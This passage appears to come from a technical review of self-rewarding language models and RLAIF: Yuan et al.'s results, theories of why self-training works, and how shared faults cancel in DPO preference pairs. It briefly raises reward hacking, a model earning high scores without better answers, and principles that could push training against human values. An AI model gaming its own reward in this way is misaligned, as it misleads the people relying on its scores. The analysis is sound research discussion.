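A preference pair doesn't include the judge's scores, so the same loss applies to a pair with averages of 4.33 and 4.00 as to one with a wider gap, even though a one-point change in one of the six evaluations would account for that difference. Such narrow gaps are less common when the pair is the best and worst of four responses than when only two are compared, but they can still occur.

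The two responses in a real preference pair can be very similar in content. In one pair that Yuan and colleagues print, the user asks for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. Both responses are numbered lists of the same eight tips, several in nearly the same words, with two tips in a different order. The chosen response names three editing apps and ends with advice to practise, while the rejected one suggests using a lamp indoors. Training on this pair can teach the model something about those details, but very little about which tips a good answer should contain.

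### Did the answers get better?

Yuan and colleagues evaluated the models' answers with AlpacaEval. They evaluated the models' judging on held-out Open Assistant data by checking how often the models' scores put two responses in the same order as the human ranking.

| Model | Training added at this stage | Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 3,200 instruction examples | Not reported | 65.1% |
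| M1 | Instruction examples and 1,630 judging examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| M2 | 3,964 pairs from M1 | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| M3 | 6,942 pairs from M2 | 20.44% | 81.7% |

In early 2024, M3's win rate of 20.44% placed it above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, and a more informative comparison is with Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta built from the same base model using more than a million human annotations and which scored 13.87%. These win rates are not adjusted for response length, and the average response more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, so quality probably improved less than the scores suggest.

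GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 256 other prompts. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of them and lost on 11.7%, with the rest ties. M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. M1 and the supervised baseline were almost level, with M1 winning 30.5% and the baseline 30.9%, so adding the judging examples didn't seem to harm the model's answers.

The researchers also judged answers themselves, comparing each model's with the supervised baseline's on 50 instructions without knowing which was which. Three of them voted on each pair, and the majority decided. M3 won 66% of these comparisons and lost 18%, and M2 won 56% and lost 20%. Even with 50 instructions, margins this wide are unlikely to be due to chance. M1 did worse than the baseline, winning 28% and losing 46%, but that is only 14 wins against 23 losses and could easily be due to chance. The test supports the claim that the two rounds improved the answers,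 though the judges had a stake in the result and did not compare M3 directly with M2.

These gains depended on training on pairs. When Yuan and colleagues instead added 11,254 responses that the model had scored 5 out of 5 to the supervised training data, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the supervised baseline and lost 30%. No other configuration they tried helped. The approach may have failed because a perfect score was a weak sign of quality. Of the responses that M1 scored 5, only 41.5% were the ones people had ranked first. Picking at random would have achieved about 35%, since there were 2.85 responses per question on average. The model was much better at ranking two responses correctly, and a preference pair uses only their order.

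### Weaker results in mathematics and reasoning

Yuan and colleagues sorted the AlpacaEval instructions by topic and found substantial gains in most categories, but not in mathematics or logical reasoning. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 for M1 to 4.17 for M3. The average for the remaining categories, such as writing and the humanities, rose from 8.55 to 9.10. The reasoning score alone was 5.30 for the supervised baseline, 4.35 for M1 and 4.80 for M3, so two rounds of self-training recovered only about half of what the model had lost in seed training.

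Yuan and colleagues blame the Open Assistant prompts, which contain few reasoning tasks. They also conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak at mathematics, and proposes having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole response.

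On standard tests with fixed answers, scores mostly drifted down between M1 and M3:

| Test | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 78.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU (multiple choice across many subjects) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

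Scores fell on seven of the nine tests in the full set, barely moved on MMLU and rose slightly on one. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, which is fair for most of the tests but generous for ARC-Easy, where the score fell by nearly six points. They point out that several tests, including ARC-Challenge, check which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability, which is very different from what the training rewards. That doesn't explain the falls on GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Other kinds of preference training have also lowered scores. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, scores dropped on some public benchmarks, an effect it called an alignment tax.

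### Did the judge get better?

The paper's most distinctive claim is that the model becomes a better judge as it trains on its own judgements. Agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% for the supervised baseline to 81.7% for M3, but 13.6 points of that increase came from training on judging examples that the researchers had filtered using human rankings. The two rounds of self-training added the other 3.0 points.

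The test set has only 541 judging examples, so a change of one or two points could be noise, but most of the other measures also improved. The rank correlation with the human order rose from 0.279 for M1 to 0.331 for M2 and 0.349 for M3. The share of questions on which the model ranked every response exactly as humans did rose from 13.1% for M1 to 14.3% for both M2 and M3. This is reasonable evidence of a small improvement, and there is no sign that the judge got worse over these two rounds.

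Any improvement in the model's judging would need explaining, because the pairs it makes for itself contain ordinary questions and answers and rarely resemble judging tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model was getting better at following instructions in general, including instructions to score a response against a list of criteria. They did not test this explanation.

### What came from outside the loop

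The model wrote every response in the preference pairs and decided every winner, but people and other models supplied much of what the process needed:

- Open Assistant's volunteers wrote the instruction examples and ranked the responses behind the judging examples.
- The researchers chose and wrote the scoring prompt.
- Llama 2-Chat 70B, a finished assistant, wrote the prompts for each round.
- Claude 2, an Anthropic model, helped decide which checkpoint to keep.

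The wording of the scoring prompt made a large difference. Yuan and colleagues first tried a prompt from earlier work that also used a five-point scale but asked the model to pick one of five descriptions of quality. With the supervised baseline as judge, the scores matched the human order of two responses only 26.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the additive prompt and 50% for random guessing. Tied scores, which can't match a human order, may account for part of the shortfall, but the rank correlation was also slightly negative, at −0.18. Training on pairs built from those scores would probably have taught the model little or made it worse. The researchers could tell which prompt to use only because they had human rankings to compare the scores with.

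Training on judging examples also mattered. In a separate run, Yuan and colleagues started from the supervised baseline, which had not been trained on them. It often failed to give its score in the required format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. Most prompts therefore produced no usable pair, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429. The models still improved on the baseline but ended far behind M2 and M3. Because this run had so many fewer pairs, the results don't separate the effect of judgement quality from the effect of having less data.

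The prompts are probably the easiest of the four inputs to replace. Llama 2-Chat received eight sample instructions at a time, six from the seed data and two it had written earlier, and produced more in the same style. A program then removed prompts that were too similar to others, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length. The researchers used a fixed model for convenience. When they gave M1, M2 and M3 the same task in 30 trials, all three produced usable new instructions every time. M2 and M3 tended to go on to answer their own instructions, so a program would have to trim the answers.

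The researchers used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop each round of DPO. They saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. At 16 pairs per step, one pass through M1's 3,964 pairs takes about 248 steps, so the first check came before the end of that pass. Claude 2's verdicts never entered the loss, but they could end a round before further training made the answers worse. Yuan and colleagues report no run without this check, so their results don't show how the loop behaves without an external signal for when to stop.

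### Limits the researchers conceded

Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary in the January 2024 preprint, which covers three iterations, counting the supervised stage, with one base model and one set of seed data. The conference version, published that July, adds a fourth iteration. It reached a win rate of 22.97%, but the gain was smaller than in the previous two iterations. They expected no further improvement from more rounds, and left open how the method would work with stronger or weaker models.

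"Self-Rewarding Language Models" did not examine reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without giving better answers. A rising score from the model's own judge can't rule this out, and most of the paper's independent measurements came from GPT-4, another language model that might share some of the judge's preferences. The main check against such shared preferences was the researchers' own reading of answers to 50 instructions.

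They also did not evaluate safety. They hoped that as the judge improved with training, it might catch harmful responses that earlier versions had missed. But none of the five points in their scoring prompt concerns harm, so a thorough and well-organised answer to a dangerous request could earn all five and become the chosen response.

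## Why should a model be able to teach itself anything?

Yuan and colleagues' model roughly doubled its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo after two rounds of training on its own judgements, though the win rates weren't corrected for response length. This seems odd given the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data can't increase the information it carries about anything else. The responses and scores in a self-rewarding round come only from the model's parameters, the prompts and random draws, so training on this output can't teach the model facts that were missing from all three.

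Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) reply in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the inequality limits how much information a model has, but not how easily the model can use it. A sudoku grid and the rules already determine the solution, yet finding it takes work. Similarly, a model may be able to produce a good answer only by writing many candidates and checking them, and training could teach it to produce that answer on the first attempt.

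It is easy to explain how a model can improve from its own answers if something outside the model checks them. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* analyses loops in which a verifier filters the model's attempts. Each round adds new information about which attempts succeeded, and a better model has more accepted attempts to learn from. After the seed stage, a self-rewarding model has only its own scores for judging its attempts.

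### The generation-verification gap

Those scores are useful only if the responses they favour really are better. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity that they could measure. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the responses that model f writes, for example the share of correct answers. A judge g scores the responses, and a weighting rule w gives more weight to those with high scores or discards those below a threshold. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average quality:

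$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here û_g is the judge's score and f[w(û_g)] is the reweighted distribution of responses. In self-rewarding training, f and g are the same model. If 60% of the model's answers are correct before judging, and 66% of the answers it keeps are correct, the gap is six points. The judge can make many mistakes and still produce a positive gap, as long as its weights correlate with quality.

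A six-point gap matters more for a model that was already 90% correct than for one that was 20% correct, so Song and colleagues also divide each prompt's gap by the room left for improvement and average the results. In the example, six points out of a possible 40 give a relative gap of 15%. Training turns the gap into better first attempts only if the new model closely reproduces the distribution of selected responses. The responses must also vary in quality, because selecting among equally good responses gains nothing.

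To measure the gap, the researchers sampled 128 responses per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had a model judge each response once. On mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all the judging methods, even though they answered some questions correctly. With a well-chosen threshold, though, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained 3.4 points by labelling its answers "Correct" or "Incorrect", so the smallest size at which a model can gain depends partly on how it is asked to judge. When the models reasoned before giving a score out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not.

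The results on two other tasks were less expected. The table gives percentages for Qwen-2 models of three sizes.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: accuracy | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Factual questions: gap | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Sudoku: gap | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

The factual questions came from Natural Questions, and the gap was close to zero at every size. A model that doesn't know who won a prize is unlikely to recognise the winner's name in its own answers. Self-rewarding could therefore do little to improve answers to such questions. This fits Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where the Natural Questions score didn't improve, although the lack of a gap doesn't explain why the score fell.

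In sudoku, only the largest models, those with 70 billion parameters or more, benefited, although checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in. Their gains were large. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the reasoning needed even to check a grid, and that their training data contained less checking of sudoku than of mathematics. The benefit depends on how well a particular model can check, and the mathematical difficulty of checking is a poor guide to that.

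Other experiments paired different models as writer and judge. The gap was larger with a more capable judge and smaller with a more capable writer, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot. This is one reason why a model that improves at writing must also improve at judging to keep its gap.

Some of the gain from training does not come from the gap. After one round, two of the Qwen-1.5 models scored higher than the sum of their starting accuracy and their gap. The extra gain came from putting answers in the required format more often, which would raise a benchmark score even if the answers themselves stayed the same.

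### Sharpening

The gap shows whether a model has something to gain from its own judgements. Huang and colleagues argue that a model can judge better than it writes because it is hard to search for the most probable response. Suppose a response can begin with token A, at 60%, or token B, at 40%. The most likely continuation has a probability of 30% after A and 90% after B, so the most probable response beginning with A has a probability of 18%, and the most probable one beginning with B has 36%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with A and misses the more probable response. Finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows an efficient general method, but computing the probability of a response already written is easy.

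Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for training that moves probability towards the responses a model itself rates most highly. The rating could be a judge's score. For their theorems, they chose something simpler, the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives the response:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

If this reward replaces the reward model's score in the usual RLHF objective, the exact solution is

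$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

When β is 1, training squares the probability of every response and rescales the results to add up to one. This makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely, without changing their order. This kind of training can make a model reliably give its most probable answer, including one that greedy decoding misses, but it can't make a correct answer more probable than a wrong one that started out ahead of it.

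Sampling sets another limit, because a program can't select a response that the model never writes. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is 2% for every prompt, the coefficient is 50. They prove that any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples that, in the worst case, grows in proportion to the coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this limit in some cases, but their worked example uses models much simpler than a modern language model.

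One experiment tested whether probable answers are good ones by drawing 50 responses per question and keeping the most probable. Across seven models and six reasoning and science tasks, this always beat ordinary random sampling. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, although every model improved on at least one task. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the method made answers worse by favouring short ones, which have higher probabilities but leave out the reasoning. A weak Llama model also did badly because its probabilities were a poor guide to correctness.

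Training on the selected responses preserved some of the benefit when the model answered only once. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on the MATH benchmark, 12% on a logic task and 2% on GSM8K, relative to its accuracy with greedy decoding. Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task that looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so these results show that sharpening can work but give little indication of how often it does.

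In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen base model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the model's average log-probability per token as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong. These results are close to what the formula predicts. The exceptions are possible because real training works from a few samples at a time and doesn't reach the exact solution.

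### A guarantee about confidence

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the mathematics to repeated rounds, in which the reward is the log-probability under the current model, so it changes as the model does. The analysis rests on the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here y_t* is the most probable response under the model in round t. The condition number is defined in the same way as the coverage coefficient, but for each round's model. It is 2 if the model gives its top response a probability of 1/2 on every prompt, and 1,000 if that probability is 1/1,000.

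The first theorem concerns a single round with n training examples. In the hardest cases, whatever the algorithm, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its top response a probability of one half or less is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose between. A diffuse starting model therefore needs a great many examples. The threshold of one half matters because greedy decoding always finds a response with a higher probability than that, and can miss one with a lower probability.

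The second theorem gives an upper limit after T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,s^{\,T-1}}}\right), \qquad s = 1+\sqrt{nc}$$

In this formula, γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and its closest rival, and c is the lowest probability of a top response on any prompt in any round. The starting model's condition number appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 examples per round and c at 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives this as the reason repeated training overcomes a poor start.

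The definition of c undercuts that reading because it covers every round, including round zero. The starting model's top response therefore has a probability of at least c on every prompt, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. This means the term that decays exponentially is never larger than the term that stays, and removing it completely can at most halve the limit. A diffuse starting model still makes c small, which keeps the term that stays large however many rounds follow.

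The guarantee also concerns only confidence. The reward is the model's own log-probability, no judge scores the content, and success means giving a high probability to the model's own top answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model starts by giving the wrong one 60% of the time. If β is 1, each round squares the odds of the wrong answer, which makes it more likely.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Condition number |
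|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 1.67 |
| After round 1 | 69% | 31% | 1.44 |
| After round 2 | 84% | 16% | 1.20 |
| After round 3 | 96% | 4% | 1.04 |

The model gets better every round by the theorem's measure. If the two labels were swapped, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 96%, but the calculation would be the same.

Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 60% on seven of ten such questions and 40% on the other three. Expected accuracy is 54% at the start and about 69% after three rounds. The model gets much worse on three questions, but its gains on the other seven outweigh the losses. Further rounds would bring accuracy closer to 70%, the share of questions on which the model preferred the right answer at the start. In experiments, training has also reinforced confident errors in real models.

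### Agreement between answers

The two-answer example treats each question separately. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes that useful information lies in how answers to different questions fit together. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

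Choosing the most probable combination of answers to related questions can reverse a preference that sharpening would only strengthen. Suppose again that the wrong answer to one question has a probability of 60%, and add a related question with two possible answers. The wrong answer to the first question is equally likely to occur with either answer to the second, so each of those pairs has a probability of 30%. The right answer to the first occurs only with the right answer to the second, so the pair with both answers right has the remaining 40% and is the most probable.

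On this account, the supervision comes from pretraining, where the model learned which answers tend to occur together. Qiu and colleagues study methods that penalise sets of answers for being improbable under some prior. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that generated the true answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. The theorem covers learning that also uses some correct labels. The method should fail on subjects the model learned poorly in pretraining. The theory applies directly to methods such as debate between models, but Yuan and colleagues' judge reads one response at a time, without seeing the answers to other questions.

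Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat self-improvement as bringing a model's behaviour into line with its own evaluations. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a model could be perfectly consistent by giving every question the same empty reply. They recommend combining any consistency objective with a loss based on ground-truth data or rewards, to rule out such trivial solutions.

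### Values learned in pretraining

Mathematics problems have correct answers, but many of the judgements in RLAIF concern harm or tact. For these, Young proposes that the model can draw on a representation of human values it has already learned from pretraining on internet text. According to this "latent value hypothesis", the model makes little use of that representation when generating ordinary text, but a written principle causes the model to use it when judging.

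The argument uses a linear model. A vector h(x, y) stands for the model's internal representation of a prompt and response, and three directions in the same space do the rest:

- v* is the direction of true value, so a response's true value is h · v* plus noise that the representation doesn't capture.
- w is the generation direction, so the log-probability of a response is h · w plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
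- v_c is the direction that principle c activates, and the judge prefers the response with the larger h · v_c.

DPO on the judge's preferences changes the generation direction from w to w + λv_c, where λ is 1/β. If the model's representations vary equally in all directions, a small step improves the policy whenever v_c points at least partly the same way as v*. In Young's two-dimensional example, the true value direction v* is (1, 0), the generation direction w is (0.1, 0.995) and the principle direction v_c is (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new generation direction is (1.05, 1.305). After rescaling to length one, its component along v* is 0.63, up from 0.1. The model's responses now depend much more on the values it already had, though it has learned no new ones.

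The noise sets a ceiling. Let ρ be the correlation between true value and the part of it that the representation captures, and σ_S the spread of true value across responses. Compared with a judge that could see true value directly, even the best possible principle loses at least

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where π is the number 3.14. A perfect judge choosing the better of two random responses gains 0.56 σ_S on average, and with ρ at 0.8 the gain falls to 0.45 σ_S. More preference pairs can't recover the difference, because the missing information isn't in the representation. Young concludes that a larger judge may be worth more than a larger dataset, and that human feedback remains necessary for values that are rare in the training text or arose after it. The detailed proof covers only the choice between two responses.

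Pretraining text also includes material that endorses cruelty and deception, so a principle might activate a direction opposed to true value. In the same example, a principle at (−0.8, 0.6) changes the policy's component along true value from 0.1 to −0.40. Young calls such principles adversarial constitutions and warns that they may not look malicious. Asking for "authenticity" or for replies that aren't preachy might have this effect. The theorem that they exist assumes that some prompt can activate a harmful direction, which is most of what it is meant to prove. Several of Bai and colleagues' principles warned against preachy replies, and their policy still became more harmless, so that wording isn't harmful in every mixture of principles.

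Young reports no new experiments and relies on three earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in 13 chat models, and that this direction exists in base models before any safety training. Pan and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's representations along only a few directions. These findings suggest that pretraining supplies something for safety training to use, but none shows that a written principle activates it.

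The third finding, that larger judges did better in Lee and colleagues' experiments, supports a weaker conclusion than Young draws from it. The larger judges agreed with human annotators more often, but the policies trained with the largest and smallest judges did equally well when their responses were equally long.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Log-probability sharpening is a special case of Young's linear model. If the judging direction v_c equals the generation direction w, training multiplies every log-probability by 1 + 1/β, which is the formula that Huang and colleagues derive. The two accounts differ only when the judge prefers a response to which the model assigns a lower probability. An experimenter could therefore sort preference pairs by whether the judge chose the more probable response, and train one copy of the model on each group. The pairs where the judge chose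 the less probable response should be useless or harmful if sharpening is the only effect, but the most valuable if principles draw out knowledge that the model doesn't use when generating.

Some evidence suggests that judging adds something beyond the probabilities a model assigns to responses. Yuan and colleagues changed the scoring prompt, which greatly improved the same model's agreement with human rankings but left the probabilities of the responses unchanged. A study by He and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Models prompted to check their own solutions reached higher accuracy than models rewarded for log-probability. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. Arithmetic is unusually easy to check, so the result may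 not carry over to judgements of style or harm.

A test of the latent value hypothesis would keep the model and responses fixed and change the principle. If the hypothesis is right, opposed principles should push the policy in opposite directions, and a principle about a norm that arose after pretraining should have little effect. A test of the coherence account could give a judge several related questions at once in one run and unrelated questions in another. If the account is right, only the first run should correct errors that the model prefers when given each question alone.

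All of these tests need a control for improvements that don't depend on the judgements being right. He et al. trained a model on single problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it still solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

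## What happens when both responses in a pair share the same fault?

"Constitutional AI" (Bai et al.) and "Self-Rewarding Language Models" (Yuan et al.) both built preference pairs by sampling one model several times on the same prompt. Responses produced this way often resemble each other. When both contain the same fault, training on the pair doesn't teach the model to avoid it, however good the judge is. When they are about equally good, the judge's choice between them is partly random. More pairs can average out this randomness, but they can't correct a fault that both responses share in every pair.

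Both problems exist within a single round, and they get worse if responses grow more alike over repeated rounds.

### Why a shared fault cancels

Suppose a response's score is a sum of features, where f_k is the amount of feature k in the response and w_k is its value:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x,y)$$

The difference between two scores, which is all that the Bradley-Terry formula uses, is then

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \sum_k w_k\,\big[f_k(x,y_c) - f_k(x,y_r)\big]$$

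If both responses have the same amount of a feature, its term in the score difference is zero. Say a user asks about the Great Wall of China, and both responses claim that people can see it from the Moon. One response gets 3 points for clarity and the other gets 1, and the false claim lowers each score by 2. The scores are then 1 and −1, so the clearer response wins with probability σ(2), or 0.88. Without the false claim, the scores would be 3 and 1, and the probability would still be 0.88.

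The same cancellation occurs in training. The gradient for w_k is proportional to the difference in feature k between the two responses. That difference is zero when both make the same false claim, so the pair doesn't change the weight on the claim. A reward model that penalised the claim would fit the pair as well as one that rewarded it.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, apply this reasoning to DPO. They approximate the policy as the reference model with adjustable weights on a fixed set of features. Each pair moves the weights along the difference between its two responses' features, so shared merits cancel just as shared faults do. In one of their examples, the task is to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. A rejected program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in the feature that matters most. A rejected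 program that returns the larger of zero and the correct answer fails only when every number is negative. Pairing it with the correct program can teach the model about that special case, but not about finding a maximum, because both programs already do so.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues tested the cancellation directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on responses with a controlled number of bold section headings, then counted the headings it produced on new prompts.

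| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with three headings | 6.1 |

Imitation training moved the model towards using three headings. DPO left it almost unchanged when both responses in each pair had three headings. When the responses differed by just one heading, DPO made the model turn nearly every word into a heading. DPO amplified the difference between the responses, not the number of headings they shared.

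### How often do two samples differ?

A fault that appears in most responses can still be missing from some of them. If each response has the fault with probability p, independently of the others, two samples differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). At 95%, that is 9.5% of pairs. Four samples, the number Yuan and colleagues used, include at least one clean response 18.5% of the time:

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.185$$

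If 95% of a model's responses share a fault, it takes 14 samples to have a better than even chance of getting at least one without it. When the fault is in 99% of responses, four samples include one without it only 4% of the time.

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the fault is equally likely on every prompt. Suppose instead that the model always shows the fault on 95% of prompts and never on the rest. The overall rate is the same, but two responses to the same prompt never differ in whether they have the fault. Factual errors are probably closer to this case, since a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may give that date every time. Carelessness and clumsy wording should vary more between samples.

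The judge also has to prefer the clean response for training to discourage the fault. A judge that doesn't notice the fault is about as likely to reject a clean response as to choose it. A judge that does notice can reward a clean response on 18.5% of prompts, or about 925 in a batch of 5,000, the size of Yuan and colleagues' first round. The cancellation argument is therefore strongest for faults that a model always commits, and much weaker for those it commits often but not always.

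### Limits of the cancellation argument

Real scores may not be simple sums. A false claim might, for instance, halve the points for clarity. In the Great Wall example, the gap would shrink from 2 points to 1, and the probability that the clearer response wins would fall from 0.88 to 0.73. The shared fault would then affect the preference, but the pair would still contain no response without the fault for the model to move towards.

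Two responses can also share a wrong answer but differ in other useful ways. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which had an initial accuracy of about 71.1%. Training on pairs with a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one raised accuracy to 73.0%, while training on pairs in which both solutions were wrong raised it to 71.9%. The researchers conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. But accuracy also rose when they trained the model to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones, so some of these small gains may depend little on which response is preferred.

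A more serious limit is that DPO can change the probability of responses outside the pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probability of "No" itself fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs.

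Cancellation helps to explain this. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state by a vector that belongs to the token. Suppose these vectors have just two coordinates, one for disagreement and one for plain wording, with invented values:

- "No" is (1, 1).
- "Never" is (1, −1).
- "Yes" is (−1, 2).

Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its internal state along the difference between their vectors, (0, 2). The two words have the same value on the disagreement coordinate, so training moves the state only along the coordinate for plain wording, where "Yes" has a higher value than "No". If "No" starts at 85%, "Never" at 10% and "Yes" at 5%, moving the state three units along that coordinate leaves "No" at 46%, "Yes" at 54% and "Never" near zero. The DPO loss falls throughout, because the probability of "No" keeps rising relative to that of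 "Never".

Razin and colleagues found that the effect is strongest when the two responses have similar internal representations. Their measure adds up the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, giving H_c for the chosen response and H_r for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A high score means that training on the pair is likely to lower the probability of the chosen response. In one experiment, DPO training meant to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

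A shared fault can therefore become more or less common even though the pair contains no information about it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche, 2026) describes how the lost probability can concentrate on outputs that were already likely. If most of those outputs also have the fault, training could make it more common. None of these experiments measured that directly.

### Near-equal responses and noisy labels

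Two responses can be hard to rank even when they share no fault. Suppose the judge's score for each response has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the true gap between the responses is 2 points, the judge picks the wrong winner about 8% of the time, compared with about 44% if the gap is 0.2 points.

Such pairs are common even when several different models write the responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined two widely used datasets in which language models had scored the responses. In about half the pairs, the scores differed by less than one point. The researchers divided the larger dataset, UltraFeedback, into three groups by the size of the gap and trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates on AlpacaEval fell as the gap shrank.

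The small-gap pairs became useful when Pang and colleagues discarded the rejected response and trained the model to imitate the chosen one. This makes sense if both responses are good, because imitation doesn't depend on telling them apart. The method is less promising for a self-rewarding model, which would be imitating its own responses. Yuan and colleagues had already tried that, and it failed.

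### Opposed prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) criticised RLAIF mainly for its noisy labels. They argued that two responses to the same prompt are often so similar in quality that labelling errors overwhelm the signal. In their example, a user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation wants to make an insulting claim about a person. One response suggests posting the claim in a tweet, and the other advises making it more general. Both help with the unethical plan, but the judge, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, gave the first a 0.42 probability of being better and the second 0.58. About 60% of the judge's labels were closer to an even split than this one.

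Their alternative, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), changes how the model writes the pair. The same model answers the user twice, once with a short note in the prompt asking for a harmless response and once with a note asking for a harmful one. RLCD automatically labels the response to the harmless prompt as the preferred one, so it needs no judge. In the reputation example, the first response now calls the plan a bad idea and warns of the consequences, while the second encourages the user to go ahead. The rest follows ordinary RLHF, with a reward model and PPO.

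Yang and colleagues kept the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the responses would differ in little except harmlessness. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of notes, modelled on the 16 principles that Bai and colleagues gave their judge.

Opposed prompts can also produce pairs in which only one response has an otherwise shared fault. Suppose a fault appears in 95% of ordinary responses, in 70% when the prompt asks the model to avoid it and in 99% when the prompt asks for it. The chosen response is then clean and the rejected one faulty in about 30% of pairs, and the reverse happens in fewer than 1%. With two ordinary samples, only 9.5% of pairs differ on the fault, and a judge still has to identify the better response. But someone has to know about the fault to write the prompts, and the model has to be able to avoid it when asked. An instruction to be accurate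 won't help much if the model has learned the wrong date for an event.

In every experiment, the model being trained was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the pairs came from either that model or a 30-billion-parameter one. Human raters compared 200 examples for each result on an eight-point scale. The two scores in each comparison add up to nine, so 4.5 each is a tie.

| RLCD against RLAIF, human ratings | Pairs from the 7B model | Pairs from the 30B model |
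|---|---|---|
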